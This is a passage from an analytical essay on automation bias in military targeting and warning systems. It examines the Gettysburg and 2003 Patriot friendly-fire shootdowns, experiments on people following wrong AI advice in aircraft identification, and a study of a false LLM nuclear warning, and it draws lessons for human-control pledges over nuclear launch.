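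The case supports part of the argument made by critics of human-control pledges, though it is not an example of blind trust in software. Less and Rogers each gave a real approval, Rogers after some hesitation, but neither corrected the false information that both had received from the same few people in one room. An American president hearing a confidence rating and a recommendation over the telephone would be in a similar position, whether the mistake came from a sensor, a program or a tired officer. The case also gives one reason to favour automation, since a program that displayed "climbing" in large letters could have helped.

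### What the Navy changed

Aegis crews can choose how much to leave to the computer. Kahn and colleagues describe the settings, which sailors call doctrines. In the least automatic setting, people identify each aircraft themselves. In others, the computer uses location, speed, course and IFF to label aircraft as, for example, friend, unknown or hostile, or it picks out threats for a person to fire on. The most automatic setting, Auto-Special, fires at anything that meets set conditions unless someone stops it. Navy training favours human decisions, with several qualified sailors helping to identify each aircraft, whereas the Army preferred the automatic mode for its similar Patriot system.

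Favouring human decisions does not necessarily make a crew slower to fire. Kahn and colleagues quote a Navy training manual from 1991, three years after the shootdown, which warned that IFF equipment might be faulty and advised getting as many aircraft as possible to look at the contact. If time was short and no correct reply came, the manual said, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". The engagement with Flight 655 had begun with almost the same assumption. A computer applying that assumption would have had the right altitude but might still have called the aircraft hostile.

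Fogarty's recommendations dealt more directly with the errors he had found. He wanted the large screens to have an option to show altitude, and the IFF console to follow the selected aircraft. He also wanted crews to practise telling airliners from attackers, for example with target drones that imitated airliners. Crowe asked for a simple "ascending" or "descending" marker, and for displays that separated crucial data from the rest. The defence secretary approved the recommendations and sent them to the Navy.

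Fogarty and Crist also called for research on stress in the crews of complex warships, and the Navy later ran a programme on tactical decisions under stress. Crist wanted battle simulations to measure how overload affected people as well as equipment. According to a summary by the Black Vault, an archive of declassified documents, a 1992 thesis noted how far studies of the Vincennes had centred on stress and looked instead at organization and context. That complaint seems fair, because stress may explain why one man misread a number but doesn't explain why no one had the job of checking it.

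### The Gettysburg, December 2024

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, mistook two American F/A-18 fighters for incoming threats and fired a missile at each. The fighters were returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman, which Gettysburg was protecting in the Red Sea from drones and missiles launched by the Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement in Yemen. The first missile destroyed its target after both crew members had ejected. The second passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the crew had also targeted a third fighter but did not fire.

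This time equipment failures were partly to blame. Link 16, the data network that shares positions between ships and aircraft, had failed for about three hours that evening, and the ship's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment had been failing on and off for weeks. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the people on watch did not know the IFF was down and thought every friendly aircraft had landed. The crew tagged the two jets as "unknown", and investigators blamed "expectation and false belief" that the two systems were working properly.

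The Vincennes crew ignored good data, whereas the Gettysburg crew seem to have taken the absence of friendly signals to mean that no friendly aircraft were there. The Gettysburg error is closer to automation bias, because the crew trusted equipment that had stopped reporting. Both crews started from an expectation, and missing information seemed to confirm it.

Again, someone with a different view of the battle recognized the mistake. The carrier group's legal officer noticed friendly symbols on what the crew had identified as a cruise missile, and someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." According to Air Force Times, the battle watch captain did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes. The two missiles left about a minute apart, so even a prompt order might not have stopped the second.

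The Navy's summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), blames too little joint training, weak cohesion and a "lack of forceful backup on the cruiser", meaning that subordinates did not press their doubts hard enough. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days operating with the group. It had also reduced its radar coverage until shortly before the shots so that its helicopter could land, and the radar plane overhead was having trouble too. TWZ quotes a naval officer saying that the IFF fault affected Aegis ships generally. The Navy says it has spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies since the incident and started 15 training initiatives.

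Crowe wrote in 1988 that, given what was in Rogers's mind, there was "no other prudent or responsible course", and the Navy disciplined nobody. The Gettysburg investigators called the captain's decision to fire "neither responsible nor prudent", and he lost his command a few weeks after the shootdown. They judged his decision by all the information available to him, including what he could have found out about his ship's faulty equipment. By Crowe's standard, a commander who approves a false report in good faith has done his job. The later standard makes him responsible for checking whether the report is true, which he can do only if he has time and a second source.

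## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in spring 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Between those incidents, an American F-16 pilot destroyed a Patriot radar that had locked on to his aircraft. In both shootdowns, the software was wrong and the soldiers responsible for catching its mistakes missed them. On the Vincennes, by contrast, the crew had misreported the airliner's climb, which the computers had measured correctly.

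A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station for its crew. Its software classifies each object the radar tracks by its flight path and other characteristics, including whether it answers an IFF query. As with Aegis, the crew can approve each shot (semi-automatic mode) or let the battery fire unless someone stops it (automatic mode). According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, the Patriots' task in Iraq was to shoot down ballistic missiles. They could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

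### The Tornado, 23 March

In the early hours of 23 March, local time, two Royal Air Force Tornados were returning from Iraq to an air base in Kuwait. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF's inquiry into the shootdown. A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on its screen indicated an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery. The equipment sent an IFF query and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire in self-defence, and it fired. The Patriot missile hit the second Tornado at about 18,000 feet, killing the pilot and the navigator.

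The Tornado had just begun its descent, and its flight path met the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. Those criteria were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide. The inquiry thought they should have been much narrower and based on the threat from Iraq.

Identification failed in both the Tornado and the Patriot battery. The Tornado's encrypted IFF system had passed a check before take-off, but the inquiry found no firm evidence that it answered any query during the mission. The most likely cause was a power failure that the cockpit did not show. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded the codes needed to check it. Loading them might not have saved the aircraft, since a power failure could have stopped both kinds of reply.

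The crew also had no good second source of information. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry called this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was cut off, not that it fired by itself. The Tornado was following the published speed and height for returning aircraft, and the inquiry thought a crew with a wider picture of the airspace would have been more likely to recognize it as friendly.

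The Ministry of Defence's summary states that the crew launched the missile but does not specify whether the battery was in automatic or semi-automatic mode. Kahn and colleagues write that in some of the 2003 incidents a person confirmed a shot at a wrongly identified track in semi-automatic mode. That description fits the Tornado better than the F/A-18, though not conclusively. If they are right and the Tornado was one of those incidents, the crew approved a shot at something the software had already labelled as a missile.

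The inquiry found that if the Patriot crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But if it had been a missile, waiting might have killed the Patriot crew. US Central Command found that the soldiers had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within their rules, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Central Command found no negligence and disciplined no one.

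### The F-16 that fired back

Soon after the Tornado was shot down, a Patriot radar locked on to an F-16 near Najaf. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* dates this to one day after the shootdown, and *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, to two days after. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile, which destroyed the radar but hurt nobody. According to the Defense Science Board, he mistook the battery for an enemy one.

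The Board's summary omits how the software had classified the F-16, which mode the battery was in and whether its crew was considering a shot. The battery did not fire, so the human decision that mattered was the pilot's judgment of whether the radar tracking him was hostile.

Other pilots had come to distrust Patriots. Trench Art quotes an F-16 pilot as saying that the batteries were "locking us up on a regular basis", and that at least the destroyed radar could no longer target pilots. UPI (2003) reports that Lieutenant Nathan White, a Navy pilot, wrote in his last email home that avoiding Patriots was one of his top concerns. A false classification can therefore do harm even if the crew never acts on it, because the people targeted can detect the radar and may react.

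### The F/A-18, 2 April

White's F/A-18 was the third aircraft. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) gives the fullest public account of his death. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on air-defence systems for more than 35 years.

After the Tornado incident, commanders wanted a "second look" before any battery fired, so they ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby. The software could then stay in automatic mode but could not shoot. On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference. According to *Machine Failing*, when Patriot radars operated close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce false missile trajectories, or "ghost tracks".

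The tactical director, an officer at battalion headquarters, ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. Hawley says the officer meant only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The missile's own seeker, which switches on as it nears the target, found no ballistic missile but did find White's aircraft, which was returning to its carrier.

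Other accounts differ. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* describes a Central Command summary which found that two batteries had mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile and that soldiers had violated launch procedures. The summary gave no further detail. In the AI Incident Database's *Incident 445*, an operator approves the shot. Hawley's account explains more, and he had studied the official investigations. But he published it 14 years later, and the investigators' reports he used are classified, so outsiders cannot check it.

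If Hawley is right, the tactical director was trying to get ready in case the machine's warning was true, more than accepting it. This precaution set off the launch because the officer had forgotten or never knew which mode the batteries were in. By contrast, when the Strategic Air Command started its bombers' engines in June 1980, nothing more could happen without a further order.

I have found no public figure for how long the crews had on 2 April. Hawley notes that ballistic missile engagements are often too short for a battery to ask a higher command for permission.

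Soldiers already had reason to doubt their screens. Robert Riggs, a CBS reporter who visited Patriot command posts during the war, said operators saw missiles that did not exist and friendly aircraft labelled as missiles. He also saw a technician from Raytheon, the manufacturer, run in shouting "Don't shoot!", according to an article in The Register (2004) that the AI Incident Database reproduces. An Army board later recommended reprimanding the tactical director, because Patriot operators can abort a missile in flight and the board thought there had been enough evidence to do so. Hawley called this hindsight bias and thought the reprimand unwarranted.

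### Two wrong shots among 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 coalition sorties in the 30 days of the war. Up to 40 American Patriot batteries and 22 from four allied countries covered the same airspace. They engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and the Board judged eight of those engagements successful and the ninth probably successful. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* quotes a Central Command spokesperson as saying that the batteries did not fire at six other Iraqi missiles because of where those missiles were going to land.

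The error rate looks very different depending on the comparison. Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 flights, or one in 20,500. But American batteries made only 11 engagements, so friendly aircraft accounted for 18 per cent of them, a share that Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, calls unacceptable. (*Machine Failing* puts it at 25 per cent, or three out of 12, but this includes the F-16 incident, in which no Patriot fired.)

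The two figures differ because there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every missile the Patriots engaged. If software mislabelled just one friendly flight in a thousand as a missile, it would produce 41 false alarms alongside nine real missiles, so about four in five alarms would be false. To keep shots at friendly aircraft to one in a hundred, the Patriots could have made only one wrong shot in about 450,000 flights, roughly a twentieth of their actual rate. The Board noted that several batteries could observe the same aircraft, so there may have been millions of opportunities for a mistake.

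These numbers don't show how often crews accepted the system's errors. Riggs's account and the F-16 pilot's complaint suggest that false tracks were common, but without a count of them, we can't tell whether crews accepted most of the errors or very few.

### How the Army taught crews to trust the system

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who ran the Army's air-defence centre, asked Hawley's laboratory how his crews had come to place what he called "absolute trust in automation". Hawley traced the problem to decades before the war.

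Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American missile-defence system of the 1970s. Engineers had designed Safeguard to intercept the opening salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space, where the computer could take over once someone gave permission. Patriot worked at lower altitudes, among objects that were far harder to identify. Early studies showed that its software handled unusual situations badly, and when the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told units not to use the automatic mode.

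That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when Patriots had to engage Iraqi Scud missiles too quickly for people to control each step. The Army came out of the war convinced that automatic operation worked, although Hawley says there were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. According to *Machine Failing*, a software timing error also stopped a Patriot from intercepting a Scud that killed 28 soldiers at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia. This shows why a commander might worry as much about missing a missile as about shooting down a friendly aircraft, though the failure had nothing to do with how much the crew trusted the software.

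Kahn and colleagues report that by 2002, Army guidance made automatic engagement the default. Operational tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but Hawley found that this information never properly reached the crews' training or procedures. Instead, the culture emphasized "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question." Training consisted largely of rote drills, so crews could pass their evaluations without having to decide whether the software was wrong. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions.

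The British inquiry described the training similarly, although it had shared information with the Army's investigators. It found that the soldiers who shot down the Tornado were fully trained, but that their training had not focused on recognizing false alarms. In this respect, the soldiers acted as the Army had trained them.

Hawley had warned about these problems in an unpublished 1992 paper. He recalls a member of the Army's investigating team telling him that the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in Iraq. The account is Hawley's own, and a general warning about automation is easier to get right than a specific one, but it suggests that the Army had the relevant research before the war.

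### Why it is hard to supervise a machine that is rarely wrong

Vane described the crews' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". People find it very hard to stay alert when almost nothing happens. Hawley adds that a long run of correct results makes checking seem pointless, so crews check less. When something goes wrong, they need time to work out what is happening before they can intervene, and a Patriot crew may have only a minute.

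Operators who watch software identify aircraft also get little practice at doing it themselves, so they get worse at it. Simulators are only a partial remedy, because routine training tends to leave out the situations that need human judgment. In Iraq, some 60 batteries had only nine ballistic missile engagements among them, so most crews probably could not learn from real engagements how reliable the system was. Their trust must have come largely from their training and Patriot's reputation.

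Hawley concludes that automation often requires more training than manual control, and that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated. He notes that American rules had for years required "positive human control" over systems like Patriot without clearly defining it. In his experience, officials considered the requirement met by little more than "a warm body at the system's control station". Critics make the same complaint about pledges of human control over nuclear launch.

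It is debatable whether the crews showed automation bias. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) argues that the term applies only if people had access to evidence against the machine and ignored it or failed to look. The paper cites the Patriot shootdowns as examples, but the Tornado case fits its definition poorly. The crew had a silent IFF system and little contact with headquarters, so they had little contrary evidence to consult. That evidence was in the air traffic plans and with people who could see more of the airspace. The Army failed by training the crew to trust the software and then sending them into combat without the means to check it.

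*Machine Failing* places more of the blame on how the Army bought the system. Raytheon developed the software in fixed stages, and soldiers tested it near the end, when major changes were too expensive. The paper argues that even experienced crews could not have prevented many mistakes, because they had too little time and information to overrule the software. This seems right about the lack of information available to the crew that shot down the Tornado, but too pessimistic overall. The British inquiry thought a short delay would probably have saved the Tornado, and on Hawley's account the F/A-18 would have survived if the tactical director had known what "ready" would do. Training can teach crews to wait and to know what "ready" does.

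### How far the comparison with nuclear warning goes

A Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire on the Tornado, whereas an American president might have about seven minutes in Blair's timeline. The warning teams are a closer match for the crew because they have roughly three minutes between the first satellite detection and their confidence rating, and they too must judge whether a track is real.

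The president also has advisers and much more authority than a junior crew, but senior people help only if they have independent information or understand what the system is about to do. On 2 April, experienced commanders above the batteries intervened, and their intervention caused the launch.

Nuclear warning systems have more sensors than a Patriot battery, which is a stronger reason for caution about the comparison. The Defense Science Board wrote that a Patriot battery "can be very much alone", whereas officers could check the false nuclear warnings of 1979 and 1980 against satellites and radars. On 2 April, a second Patriot battery did not prevent the error. Both batteries reported a missile, and if the ghost-track explanation is correct, they did so because their radars were close together.

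Waiting also carries different risks for a president than for the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado. The crew thought a missile was about to hit them, whereas a president need not fire at once if Chambers and colleagues are right that submarines would survive an attack. At least in the American system as officials describe it, an officer who misunderstands a software setting also cannot cause a nuclear launch that way, because someone must give a separate order.

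Nuclear warning crews have a harder job than Patriot crews in one respect, because they can't learn from experience what a real attack looks like. Patriot crews in Iraq faced nine real missiles among thousands of friendly flights, but no nuclear warning crew has ever faced a real attack.

### What changed after 2003

After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, without approval from its own controllers. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly to get that approval, so Hawley thought the rule effectively took Patriot out of the war. No battery fired again, but luckily there were no more missiles to shoot down. Similar restrictions were still in force when he wrote in 2017.

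The Defense Science Board recommended fixing the encrypted IFF system, which had performed poorly in many training exercises, and improving data exchange between air-defence systems. It also wanted safe return corridors for aircraft and more operator control over Patriot's main actions. This would require new software, displays and training. The Board and Hawley both accepted that a largely automatic system would be necessary against a heavy missile attack. Hawley feared that crews who trusted the software too little could be overwhelmed. In Britain, the head of RAF Strike Command called for an IFF check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure.

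The Army changed its command procedures to add more oversight of firing decisions. It also began using incidents like those in Iraq to teach trainees that the software could be wrong and how to question its classifications. Hawley thought the most important change was perhaps the acceptance that the system makes mistakes. But in 2017 he found that training was not much longer than before and that soldiers still moved on before they became truly proficient. In tests of new Patriot software, crews still made the same kinds of mistakes, especially when the tests departed from the script.

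## Experiments on aircraft identification with wrong advice

Nobody counted the false tracks that Patriot crews saw in Iraq, so no one can calculate how often the crews accepted the software's mistakes. Researchers can measure this in an experiment because they decide when the machine will be wrong. In two linked experiments, people did a simplified version of the Patriot crews' task, telling friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft.

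For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in 2022, with 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same aircraft identification task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

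### The task

Participants learned to recognize their own country's aircraft by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. They practised five times with no time limit and found out after each attempt whether they were right. They then completed ten test rounds, with either 10 or 7 seconds to answer. In the five easier rounds, the features were partly hidden, but a careful person could still work out the right answer. In the five harder rounds, one feature was completely hidden.

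After answering, participants usually received advice from a supposed team member and could keep or change their answer. The researchers varied three things at random:

- whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst
- whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested
- whether the advice was right

In some rounds participants got no advice. They read that their team could not reach them, and their first answer stood.

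The researchers mainly measured whether people changed their answer. They set whether the advice was correct independently of how they described the adviser, so an AI described as well tested was wrong as often as one described as untested.

### A little knowledge of AI

Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew a little about AI to trust it most. They based this on the Dunning–Kruger effect, the tendency of people with slight knowledge of a subject to overestimate how well they understand it. They expected people who knew nothing about AI to be wary of it, and people who knew a lot to understand its limits. They scored each participant's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it, and combined the scores into an index from zero to one.

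The results matched that expectation. People at the bottom of the index changed their answer about 20 per cent of the time after advice from an AI. The rate rose to 25 per cent in the middle and fell to 16 per cent at the top.

The evidence that slight knowledge of AI goes with more switching is stronger than the evidence that deep knowledge reverses this, because few participants knew much about AI. Only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions about it correctly, and three-quarters scored below about 0.31 on the index. The 16 per cent also comes from a fitted model, in which a person's tendency to switch depends on 1.289*x* − 1.547*x*², where *x* is the index score. This expression peaks at *x* = 1.289 / (2 × 1.547), or about 0.42, and the model predicts 16 per cent only at a score of one. The highest score in the summary table is 0.86, where the model predicts about 19 per cent, almost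 the same as for people who knew nothing. The unadjusted averages do fall after the middle of the range, so the curve may be real.

Switching is also not always a sign of over-trust, because about half the advice was right and people who drop a wrong answer for a right one have used the adviser well. Horowitz and Kahn partly address this in an appendix that examines whether each switch improved the answer. Among people who had done badly in practice, only about half the switches were improvements for those who knew little about AI, compared with nearly 70 per cent for those who knew a lot.

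Participants' self-confidence also mattered. People who got every practice round wrong changed their answers more than 25 per cent of the time after AI advice, while those with perfect practice scores did so 18 per cent of the time. People with more trust in AI switched more often when they read that the system was well tested, but the description of its testing made little difference to people who distrusted AI in general.

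### Cadets and the public

Horowitz and Kahn had argued that the general public was a fair stand-in for the military personnel who identify aircraft, since there was no reason to think the two groups would do the task differently. The cadet experiment provided evidence that they might. Kahn and colleagues limited this comparison to AI advice in the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against what they saw.

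| Result | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Practice rounds answered correctly | 52% | 77% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of easier rounds with AI advice | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) | 3.9% (20 of 516) |
| Rejected correct AI advice, as a share of the same rounds | 45.1% (718 of 1,592) | 44.4% (229 of 516) |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of rounds with wrong advice, adjusted | 18.2% | 8.3% |

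By either measure, the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public. They switched in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the researchers described the adviser as well tested and in 4.6 per cent when they did not, while the description made little difference to the public. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. It would be if the test record were accurate, but in the experiment the description had no connection with whether the advice was right, so the cadets were trusting a label. Petrov faced a similar label in 1983, when the Soviet computer gave a false alarm its highest reliability rating.

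Both groups treated the AI much like the human analyst. Cadets switched in 6.5 per cent of rounds with AI advice and 6.1 per cent with human advice, and the public's rates were also close. At least in this task, much of what looks like automation bias may be a general willingness to take advice.

### Why the percentages differ

The 9.0 and 18.2 per cent figures measure nearly the same behaviour against different totals. Four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, so 236 cadets with five easier rounds each should have produced about 524 easier rounds with AI advice, close to the 516 in the table. The lower percentages therefore seem to count all of these rounds, including those where the advice was right. Halving the totals to remove those rounds gives about 18.0 per cent for the public (143 of 796) and 7.8 per cent for cadets (20 of 258). Kahn and colleagues adjusted for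 age, sex, practice score, and knowledge of and trust in AI, which moved the estimates only slightly, to 18.2 and 8.3 per cent.

The same arithmetic makes the 45 per cent figure look doubtful. If about half the rounds had correct advice, both groups "rejected" it in roughly nine out of ten of those rounds. The cadets had answered 77 per cent of practice rounds correctly, so in most rounds with correct advice their first answer was probably already right and they had nothing to change. The researchers seem to have counted these rounds as rejections too, though they acknowledge that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it, not because they distrust the AI. Their conclusion that people were more likely to reject correct advice than to follow wrong advice is therefore unsafe.

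The 18.2 and 8.3 per cent figures probably understate how often people would accept a warning system's wrong answer. They leave out people who misidentified the aircraft, then kept their answer when the AI gave the same one. Those people would not have caught the AI's mistake. If first answers in the test rounds were as accurate as in practice, the public ended up agreeing with wrong AI advice about two-thirds of the time (48 per cent who were already wrong plus 18 per cent who switched), and cadets about 31 per cent of the time (23 plus 8). These estimates are rough because the practice rounds had no time limit, but they show that a person's own skill at the task matters at least as much as resistance to wrong advice.

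### Why the cadets may have done better

Kahn and colleagues think military education and training in AI probably helped, but say their experiment cannot prove it. West Point teaches every cadet about working with AI, and the cadets scored much higher than the public on the AI index. But once the researchers accounted for which group each person belonged to, the index did not predict who followed wrong advice. Practice scores did not predict it either, although five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill.

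The groups also differed in ways the adjustments did not cover. The public sample came from nine countries and the cadets from one academy. The public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become common. Kahn and colleagues reply that identifying a drawing of an aircraft needs no knowledge of technology. That is reasonable for the aircraft, but people's expectations of an AI adviser may well have changed between 2022 and 2025.

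Effort is another possible explanation. The public scored 52 per cent in practice, and guessing between the two possible answers would have scored 50 per cent. Many may not have understood the task or may not have been trying. Following an adviser who claims to be well tested is sensible for someone who is guessing, even if the advice turns out to be wrong. The cadets took part through a compulsory international relations course and received a small grade bonus. The 45 per cent who responded to the course director's email may also have been keener than their classmates.

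The result is also based on only 20 mistakes by cadets. The 95 per cent confidence interval for their adjusted rate is 4.4 to 12.1 per cent, against 15.0 to 21.3 per cent for the public. A real difference between the groups therefore seems likely, though its cause and exact size are unclear.

These rates are harder to apply to a warning centre. Participants faced no consequences for mistakes. According to Defense One (2026), one hypothesis was that the pressures of battle would make military people more inclined to trust faulty outputs, but a twelve-minute survey for course credit cannot recreate those pressures. The cadets had not yet served as officers, let alone worked in missile warning. Warning officers also know that a real attack is extremely unlikely on any given day, whereas participants had no such reason to doubt an "enemy" answer. That should make officers harder to fool than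 the cadets, though other differences suggest the opposite.

### When the machine is usually right

A more accurate machine can make people worse at catching its remaining mistakes. Lyell and Coiera, in a review that Kahn and colleagues quote, found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. This finding, sometimes called the reliability paradox, matches Hawley's account of Patriot crews, who stopped checking because they so rarely found anything.

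A worse machine isn't necessarily safer, because it also makes more mistakes. The cadet experiment gives a sense of the trade-off, since the public's adjusted rate of following wrong advice was about 2.2 times the cadets'. If more reliable software made a crew as trusting as the public instead of as cautious as the cadets, it would have to make fewer than half as many errors as the old software to reduce the number of errors the crew followed. Good software could easily do that, but its remaining errors would be the unusual ones, which crews would have had little practice recognizing.

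The aircraft experiments could not test this effect, because their AI was wrong about half the time and participants saw only ten rounds. Participants were told whether they were right only during practice, so they had no track record on which to base trust in the AI. A crew that has watched a system give correct results for years might accept its mistakes more readily than the cadets did.

### Time, and who answers first

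In both experiments, participants had to give their own answer before they saw the AI's, which probably made them harder to mislead. Romeo and Conti's *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (2025), a review of 35 experiments with almost 20,000 participants, describes work by Agudo and colleagues in which people judged whether a defendant was guilty. Those who saw an AI's suggestion before making up their minds were significantly more likely to agree with it when it was wrong. Buçinca and colleagues found that people relied less on wrong AI advice when the software made them think for themselves, for example by requiring an initial decision, although they liked these versions less.

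Warning crews often cannot form their own judgment before seeing the software's classification. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado saw a symbol that the software had already classified as a missile. Having officers judge the raw data first might help, but it would use up some of the roughly three minutes that American warning teams have before they must report their confidence. It also would not guarantee better judgments. Cabitza and colleagues, whose work is also in the review, found that doctors who answered first sometimes clung to their own diagnosis, and sometimes trusted the AI too much afterwards because it had agreed with them.

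Evidence about time pressure is limited. Horowitz and Kahn found that people switched slightly more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds both gave them less time and hid more of the aircraft. Cao and colleagues tested time more directly in 2023 with 40 people. Participants who had less time to decide after seeing an AI's suggestion moved closer to it, while those who had longer to look at the problem beforehand relied more on their own judgment. The effect was weaker in a task that required spatial reasoning. If this holds in a warning centre, a few extra seconds with the sensor data before an alert appears might be as useful as extra time afterwards.

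More recent experiments have used military settings, but none of those in the review involved missile warning. Alami and colleagues (2025) had 30 people command simulated drones, and Romeo and Conti infer from this work that people may rely on a machine both because they trust it and to reduce their mental workload. Tatasciore and Loft (2025) had 160 students manage simulated uncrewed vehicles and gave them feedback intended to correct their trust, but the feedback did not help.

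### Which kinds of training help

Skill at the task seems to protect people from wrong advice better than general knowledge about AI does. Kücking and colleagues tested 210 nurses and doctors, and those who had training in wound care or were better at diagnosis to begin with were less likely to agree with wrong AI advice. Agreement with wrong advice was more likely among those who thought AI was more beneficial. Dikmen and Burns found that people without expertise relied less on wrong predictions about borrowers when they were given some relevant knowledge about loans.

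But wrong advice can still mislead experts. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to assess mammograms with suggestions from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from about 80 to 20 per cent among the least experienced radiologists and from about 82 to 46 per cent among the most experienced. The result for the most experienced is more worrying than the cadets' 8 per cent error rate, because these were specialists doing their own job. However, the experiments measured different things, and reading a mammogram is much harder than comparing the shape of a wing with a picture.

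The radiologists also missed problems that the AI had not flagged, and experienced radiologists made these omission errors as often as inexperienced ones. Matzen and colleagues found that people had more trouble noticing a target that an AI had missed than rejecting a false alarm. Neither aircraft experiment could detect this kind of error, because participants could revise their answers only after receiving advice. The cadets' good result is therefore not evidence that a trained crew would notice a launch that the software had filtered out.

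Telling people about a machine's weaknesses may help, though the results vary. Kupfer and colleagues asked 93 people to select job candidates with an AI's help. Those told that the system could make mistakes checked its recommendations more carefully. Emphasizing that they were responsible for the decision had no significant effect, which matters for the human-control pledges because they rely largely on making a human responsible. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues gave 92 radiologists either positive or negative information about AI before they read mammograms, and found no significant difference in their diagnoses.

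Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish two kinds of automation bias, which helps explain why training might work in some cases and not in others. In weak automation bias, people follow a machine without checking easily found evidence against it. In strong automation bias, they know of that evidence and follow the machine anyway. Participants in the aircraft experiments had already looked at the aircraft before they changed a right answer to a wrong one, so their mistakes were closer to the strong kind. Better habits or more time might prevent the weak kind, such as when a crew never looks at the raw data. An officer who has seen the evidence and still defers needs something else, such as confidence in his or her own reading and permission to act on it.

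Some researchers doubt that automation bias is the right description. Selten and colleagues gave 124 police officers recommendations that either matched or contradicted their professional judgment, and the officers mostly followed the ones they already agreed with. This is confirmation bias, the habit of favouring information that fits one's existing beliefs, and it resembles what happened on the Vincennes.

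### What officers say about trusting AI

Studies of serving officers are rarer, and they mostly ask about attitudes. For *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026), Lushenko surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. He used a conjoint experiment, in which people judge hypothetical systems whose features vary at random, to find out which features affected their answers. Officers trusted AI more in strategic decisions if it was precise, had a non-lethal purpose, left some control to humans and was subject to international oversight. Lushenko argues that this contradicts claims that military people defer to machines uncritically. His earlier paper, *Trust but verify* (2024), reported similar caution among service members, who questioned the merits of teaming up with machines in a war against a major power.

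These attitudes are reassuring, but they may not predict what officers would do. Gaube and colleagues found that radiologists rated diagnostic advice as worse when they thought it came from an AI, yet relied on it anyway. Lushenko's result also suggests that if officers trust a system more because a human remains in control, pledging human control at the end of the process could make them less careful in earlier steps. Nobody seems to have tested this, though it would not be hard to add to an experiment like the one with the cadets.

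## An experiment with a false AI warning of a North Korean launch

The participants in the aircraft experiments had no track record on which to base their trust in the AI, and in the scenario they read, a mistake could not start a war. An undergraduate thesis by Tao Burga comes closer to the nuclear case on both counts. Burga wrote it for a degree in behavioural decision sciences at Brown University, according to *Tao Burga*, a staff profile from IAPS, a think tank that works on AI policy. *AI-nuclear integration*, Burga's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises the results and links to the full manuscript.

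The 113 participants each worked through five invented crises between the United States and North Korea. Each crisis came with 25 warning indicators, which ranged from "no abnormalities" to a sudden near-silence in communications that might mean a switch to secret channels before an attack. Participants had one minute and 45 seconds to read the indicators, estimate the chance that North Korea would launch, and decide whether to strike first. Even if they spent all of that time reading, they had only about four seconds per indicator.

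One group had only the indicators. The other two also read a risk assessment based on the same indicators, which they believed came from a language model trained on military and nuclear security data. Burga controlled what the assessments contained. The first four crises came in random order, and after each one participants found out whether North Korea had launched. In one of the two groups with AI assessments, the assessments roughly matched the outcome every time, while in the other, one assessment wrongly rated a low-risk crisis as very dangerous.

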